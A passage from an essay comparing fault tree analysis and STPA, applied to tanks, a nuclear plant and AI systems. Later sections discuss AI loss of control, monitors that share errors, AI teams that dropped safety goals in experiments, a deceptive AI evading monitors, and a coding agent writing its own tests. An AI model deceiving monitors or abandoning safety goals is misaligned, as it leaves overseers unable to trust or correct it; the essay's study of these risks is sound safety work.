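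This weakens any comparison in which the STPA analysts had the earlier results to build on, as Leveson did with MITRE's tree. Ladkin still rates STPA above the traditional methods as engineers usually practise them. Leveson wrote in 2026 that there had been very few scientific comparisons of STPA with HAZOP, and that the STPA teams in many of the published ones were inexperienced. Their inexperience could make STPA look worse than it is.

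It is also unclear how much the results depend on who does the analysis. One way to find out would be to have several teams apply STPA to the same system, but in Stuttgart only one group applied it to each system, and the car study had one STPA analyst and the fertiliser study one STPA team. Sulaman and colleagues think it highly likely that two risk analysts who start with the same information will reach different results. Koivisto (2025) writes in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that the number of scenarios in an STPA depends greatly on how far the analyst combines similar causes.

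Leveson and Thomas argue that STPA can tolerate some mistakes. For example, an analyst who labels a command as feedback will miss the danger of its absence in step 3, but should catch it in step 4 when asking about missing feedback. This is a sensible reason to expect some agreement between analysts, but it is not a measurement of how much they agree.

### What happens to the probability?

STPA does not give the probability of an accident or rank its scenarios by importance. Leveson defines risk by how well a system's controls enforce its safety constraints, not by the probability and severity of failures. For the tank, STPA produces the requirement to sense the valve's position, but the owners cannot use STPA to work out how often the tank would burst with the new sensor, or whether to spend the money on a third valve instead.

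This is a particular problem for existing systems, whose owners probably can't fix everything on a long list. Koivisto explains that the calculated frequency of a nuclear accident is often less interesting than the measures of how much each component matters to the risk. Plant owners can use these measures to decide where to spend a limited safety budget.

Koivisto tested STPA as an input to the probabilistic risk assessment of the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland. The test covered a backup system that pumps water into the spent fuel pool if the main cooling stops. Staff start the pump and set most of the valves by hand. The plant already had a fault tree for the system, based on an FMEA that listed 40 ways components could fail and a human reliability analysis that listed four operator errors.

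STPA identified all 40 component failures and described the operator errors in more detail. The existing model uses a single probability that the operators will either fail to see that they need the system or fail to operate it. In one STPA scenario, an operator connects the pump to an emergency tank that is already empty, perhaps because the instructions are incorrect or the operator misunderstands the situation.

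Koivisto nevertheless concluded that the benefits for the risk assessment did not justify using STPA. It took extra time, and its scenarios had no probabilities. FMEA was probably more efficient for finding single-component failures. The plant also keeps its model of human error fairly simple so that it is easier to maintain. Nuclear experts found the control diagram the most useful part of STPA because it brought information from many documents into one figure.

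The backup system is simple and has no automated control, so it was an unfavourable test for STPA. Koivisto expects the method to become more useful as nuclear plants rely more on software. Koivisto also mentions two other attempts to adapt it. Bao and colleagues (2023) used a version of STPA to look for common-cause failures in digital control systems with redundant parts. Berger and colleagues (2024) added risk priority numbers to an STPA of the feedwater system at Olkiluoto, another Finnish nuclear plant.

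A risk priority number gives a ranking but not a probability. In the car study, the FMEA analyst calculated it by multiplying scores from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Sulaman and colleagues warn that the result can mislead. An attacker posing as a measuring device scored only 15 out of 125, despite the highest severity score, because the analyst thought this very unlikely.

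Another way to combine the methods is to find causes with STPA and put them into a fault tree. Leveson wrote in 2004 that STPA could generate fault trees, but she saw no reason to do so for systems like TCAS, because almost none of the boxes could have a meaningful probability. The tank is easier. Suppose its owners replace the misleading lights with a position sensor that wrongly shows a stuck valve as open 1 time in 500, an invented figure. The operator is otherwise perfect, and each valve still sticks 1 time in 1,000. If all these events are independent,

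P(backup stays shut) = 0.002 + 0.001 − 0.000002 = 0.002998

P(burst) = 0.001 × 0.002998 = 0.000002998

or about 1 in 330,000 demands, compared with 1 in 1,000 with the misleading lights. A sensor ten times as reliable would improve this only to about 1 in 830,000, because most of the remaining risk would come from the backup valve itself sticking.

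## Does the criticism apply to AI systems that learn?

An engineer can state in one line what a valve's position sensor should do, so it is clear when the sensor has failed. This is much harder for a learning system, which learns its behaviour from data and may change with retraining or use. The main examples today are large language models, which power chatbots and coding assistants. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues explain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) that nobody assembles such a model from parts with known functions. Training fits a vast set of numbers to the data, and developers have no complete blueprint of the model's internal logic.

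### What would a basic event be?

Some learned components fit into a fault tree fairly well. Suppose a hospital trains a program to recognise sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and requires it to catch 95 percent of cases. "Program misses a case" is a clear event, and the hospital can estimate its probability from patients whose outcomes it knows. As with the missile programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, the estimate holds only for a mix of cases similar to the one it was based on.

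A general-purpose model has no such requirement for most of what it does. Its developer can write rules of conduct but can't specify the right response to every request. Jackson and colleagues add that language models can fail in ways that hide the error, whereas the next test reveals a stuck valve.

A model can also contribute to harm by doing exactly what its user asked. Touzet and colleagues sketch a fault tree for a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election, in which one cause is an AI system producing convincing fakes. This can be a basic event even though the system has not failed. However, the sketch joins its causes with a string of ANDs and ORs without brackets, so on the usual reading, amplification by recommendation algorithms would be enough to destabilise an election without any fakes.

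For deliberate misuse, the basic events can be the steps an attacker has to complete. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) divide a cyberattack into steps, such as getting into the target's computers, and keep dividing until an expert can estimate the probability of each one. They model the AI system as making a step more likely to succeed, so they don't have to define what its failure would be.

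Fault tree analysis is harder to apply to loss of control. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) defines this, for AI systems at work inside a company, as a situation in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes the systems make in time to prevent serious harm. The paper notes that there is no established way to break loss of control down into steps and no catastrophic case to learn from.

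### Do similar models make the same mistakes?

People often use one language model to check another, for much the same reason that the tank has two valves. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

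These figures can't go straight into the beta-factor model. They show how often two wrong models agree, while β depends on how often the second model is wrong when the first one is. Both matter if a system accepts any answer on which two models agree. Suppose each model is wrong on 10 percent of questions. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over three wrong options, the system accepts a wrong answer on

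0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.0033

or 1 question in 300. If the second model is instead wrong half the time when the first is, an invented figure, and they then agree 60 percent of the time, it accepts a wrong answer on

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.03

or 1 in 33, nine times as often.

Newer results support the same conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent and at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Weak models outvoting strong ones could explain some of that shortfall, but hardly all of it, because 15 models with independent errors, each right 84 percent of the time, would produce a wrong majority on only about 1 question in 1,000.

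Confidence doesn't reliably expose these errors either. In a small comparison of 46 questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that all four models, from two companies, got the same six wrong. The companies' models tended to be confident in the wrong answers they shared. Some of these cases may be due to flawed questions, because if the answer key is wrong, every good model will appear to make the same mistake.

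A fault tree can include errors shared by two AI models as a common cause. Data on these errors are easier to collect than data on shared pump failures, because researchers can put the same million questions to both models, whereas common-cause failures at nuclear plants are now rare. But exam questions are a poor substitute for the situations a safeguard has to deal with, especially if somebody is trying to defeat it. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk assume their parameters are independent, and that this "is rarely justified". With ten parameters, estimating the correlations instead would add 45 uncertain numbers, one for each pair.

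### How long does a tree stay valid?

By the standard of the *Fault Tree Handbook*, a retrained model is a new system and needs a new analysis, even if the labels in the tree stay the same. Carlucci and colleagues describe what can go wrong when a company replaces the model behind its coding agent, a program that writes and runs code with little supervision. The agent's behaviour changes overnight, but the monitoring is still set up for the old model.

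The company can rerun its tests on the new model, and automated tests are quick, but they work best for fairly common errors. If a safeguard passes 3,000 random trials without a failure, testers can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than 1 time in 1,000 under those conditions. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than 1 time in 1,000,000 takes about 3,000,000 trials without a failure, and the conditions have to resemble actual use.

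Murray and colleagues try to make their estimates last longer by linking them to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Experts estimate how likely an attack step is to succeed if the attacker has a model that can solve tasks up to a given difficulty. When a new model appears, analysts can look up its score instead of starting again. This saves a lot of work, since a single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time effort. But the link between benchmark scores and attack success is a judgement, and a benchmark becomes useless once models solve nearly all of it.

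Jackson and colleagues base their findings partly on a workshop of 22 experts. The participants generally agreed that updating on a fixed schedule is not enough, and that new evidence, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, should prompt an update. They also doubted that the field has the resources to keep up.

### Safe agents in an unsafe team

Even an up-to-date test of one AI agent may not show how several will behave together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on the same jobs, using five Anthropic models. In the two software tasks, each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The manager divided up the work, and the programmers had no contact with each other.

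One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The agents had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost across all 100 to at least $1,445. The goals were incompatible by design, and the experiment measured which one the agents gave up. The other task, recommending news articles that drew many readers but contained little misinformation, had the same kind of conflict.

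The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams scored on safety, averaged over about 30 runs per arrangement. The sepsis score is the share of cases caught, and the news score is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

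Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer therefore couldn't have predicted how the team would behave from the behaviour of the single agent, or from the team's results on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix a problem they found outside their own part. Differences in testing, finding and fixing problems accounted for 84 percent of the sepsis gap, but only 16 percent of the news gap, where the effect was not statistically significant. These figures are correlational, because the experiment did not assign agents to test or not. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write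 a safety specification and appoint one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program.

This resembles Leveson's component interaction accidents, since each programmer could finish the assigned part while nobody looked after the whole. An analyst could put "no agent tests the finished program" in a fault tree, but would need data from teams to give it a probability. STPA would prompt the analyst to ask who is responsible for the whole program and what feedback they get, which points fairly directly to a safety lead. But nobody ran STPA on these teams beforehand, so the experiment does not test it. The experiment also covers only one developer's models and tasks that force a choice between two goals. On a third type of task, writing consulting proposals, the gap was clear for Opus 4.1 but smaller for most of the other models.

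### Should analysts set fault trees aside?

Carlucci and colleagues considered using fault trees to analyze loss of control but decided against it for two reasons. The first is that fault trees trace accidents to the failure of individual parts. This is true of much practice, but as earlier sections showed, the method also allows events that are not failures. The second, stronger reason is that a fault tree needs a distinct event to explain, and people may lose control of an AI system gradually, without any such event.

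Carlucci and colleagues instead used public documents to reconstruct a generic AI developer that uses a coding agent internally, then applied three methods to it. The first, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), is related to STPA and is used to check an early description of a system for gaps. They found about 50. For example, the documents do not name who carries out catastrophic risk assessments, who reports incidents or who can pause a deployment. They name someone who can expand the use of a model, but nobody with the corresponding power to restrict it. Carlucci and colleagues stress that companies may have such people without saying so publicly.

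STPA drew attention to delay. For instance, the oversight team may order an agent to stop only after the agent has done harm, because the warning reached them late or the decision needed too many approvals. The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), looks for ways in which normal variation in everyday work can add up to an accident. It suggested that staff under pressure might gradually relax several safeguards at once. Code reviewers might also check the code less independently after reading the agent's explanation.

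These are plausible problems, and testing the model alone would not have revealed them. But Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that any of them occurs in a real company. They say that other analysts would probably produce a different list, and they do not rank the problems by importance. They also used language models to suggest many of the candidate scenarios. And because they did not draw a fault tree for the same company, we can't tell from the exercise what a careful fault tree would have missed.

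Touzet and colleagues keep fault trees in a set of tools that also includes STPA. Murray and colleagues go further and build small trees into a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows how the probability of each event depends on the events that influence it. This helps account for causes that affect several events, such as an attacker's skill. Suppose an attack requires five steps. Half of attackers are skilled and complete each step 90 percent of the time, while the others complete each step 10 percent of the time. Each step succeeds half the time on average, so multiplying the averages gives about 3 percent for the whole attack (0.5⁵). The correct figure is about 30 percent, nearly all of it from skilled attackers (0.5 × 0.9⁵).

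Supporters of numerical estimates argue that some decisions need them. American aviation rules, for example, require that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. A regulator can't enforce a limit like that with a list of scenarios. Numerical forecasts can also be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage from cybercrime and nothing changes, its developers know they have to revise it.

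Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the method leaves out routes to harm that nobody listed and ignores the likelihood that easier attacks will attract more attackers. To check their reviewers, they gave one cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of them deliberately false, and the expert objected to all three. This shows that the expert was reading carefully, but it is little evidence that the other nine probabilities were right. They also experimented with a language model playing five experts. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system as the one under assessment.

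The two sides are closer than they may seem. SaferAI, the organisation behind the quantitative method, also employs one of Carlucci's co-authors, and Carlucci and colleagues cite SaferAI's work on cyberattacks as an example of the approach. But Murray and colleagues intend the method to cover loss of control as well, while Carlucci and colleagues say every stage of it breaks down for that risk.

### A 1 in 8 chance of losing control?

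A preprint posted in June 2026 shows what can happen when analysts put numbers on loss of control anyway. It combines a fault tree with a simulation and gives a 12.8 percent probability, about 1 in 8, that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. The tree has six threats, such as an AI system that deceives its developers, and each threat has to get past two or three barriers. For deception, the central estimates are a 20 percent chance that the threat arises and chances of 60, 50 and 45 percent that the three barriers fail:

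0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.027

or 2.7 percent. Adding up all six threats in this way gives 12.4 percent, close to the simulation's result.

The multiplication assumes that the barriers fail independently, as the preprint states. But a system that can deceive its monitors may well be able to deceive the people who train it. If the barriers against each threat instead failed together as often as their individual probabilities allow, the chance of getting past all of them would equal the failure probability of the best barrier. For deception this gives 0.20 × 0.45, or 9 percent, and the six threats add up to about 38 percent. If the other inputs are right, the true total is presumably between the preprint's figure and this one. However, the preprint also treats the threats as mutually exclusive, which overstates the total by counting twice any future in which two of them succeed.

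The simulation's 90 percent interval is only 11.3 to 14.4 percent, which the preprint presents as a sign of robustness. The interval is narrow largely because the simulation draws each of the 23 inputs independently, so high values for some cancel out low values for others. But experts who are too pessimistic about one threat are probably too pessimistic about the rest. In the preprint's own test, moving just the six threat probabilities up or down together gives a much wider range, from 8.2 to 17.9 percent. The interval also doesn't account for uncertainty about whether these are the right threats and barriers. Many of the inputs are loose inferences from the literature, with a note that no direct quotation supports them.

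Jackson and colleagues explain why such questions are hard to settle. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the AI catastrophes in these models have not happened. Nor is there consensus on whether fault trees, Bayesian networks or something else suits each kind of risk. Workshop participants leaned towards using several models and comparing them. Two models might give very different estimates of the expected damage but still show that the same safeguard would reduce it most, which is often what a decision-maker needs to know. Participants also thought that many current estimates are lower bounds because they cover only some of the possible scenarios, which makes them a weak basis for declaring a system safe.

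### Can STPA analyse a controller that learns?

STPA has its own difficulties with learned controllers. An analyst could trace the valve operator's mistaken belief to the indicator lights, and a programmer can look up the process model in ordinary software. A language model must also represent its situation somehow, but nobody can simply read that representation from its internal numbers, and Touzet and colleagues say that research into doing so has had limited results.

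An AI system could also have an accurate process model and pursue a goal that its developers did not intend, in which case better feedback would not make it safer. The valve operator, by contrast, wanted to relieve the pressure but had false information. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of FRAM, which assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately adapted its behaviour to avoid monitoring would violate that assumption.

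The analyst also has to know the control structure. A developer can map its own, but outsiders have to guess parts of it, and the structure may change as the agent works. Carlucci and colleagues describe a coding agent that gradually writes more of the company's code, including the tests later used to check the agent. If the agent has a systematic bias, the tests may end up with the same bias.

The best reply is that STPA can analyse the system around the model without explaining the model. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, an automated checker decides whether a model's answers comply with company policy, and staff can overrule it. The unsafe control action is that the checker approves a dangerous answer and the override comes too late. Even without knowing why the checker made the mistake, the analyst can require certain answers to wait for a person's approval.

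Such requirements are useful only if the outside controls work. People can't review everything, so a company may prefer to add a second automated checker. If both checkers are language models, they may approve the same dangerous answers, and STPA does not estimate how often that would happen.
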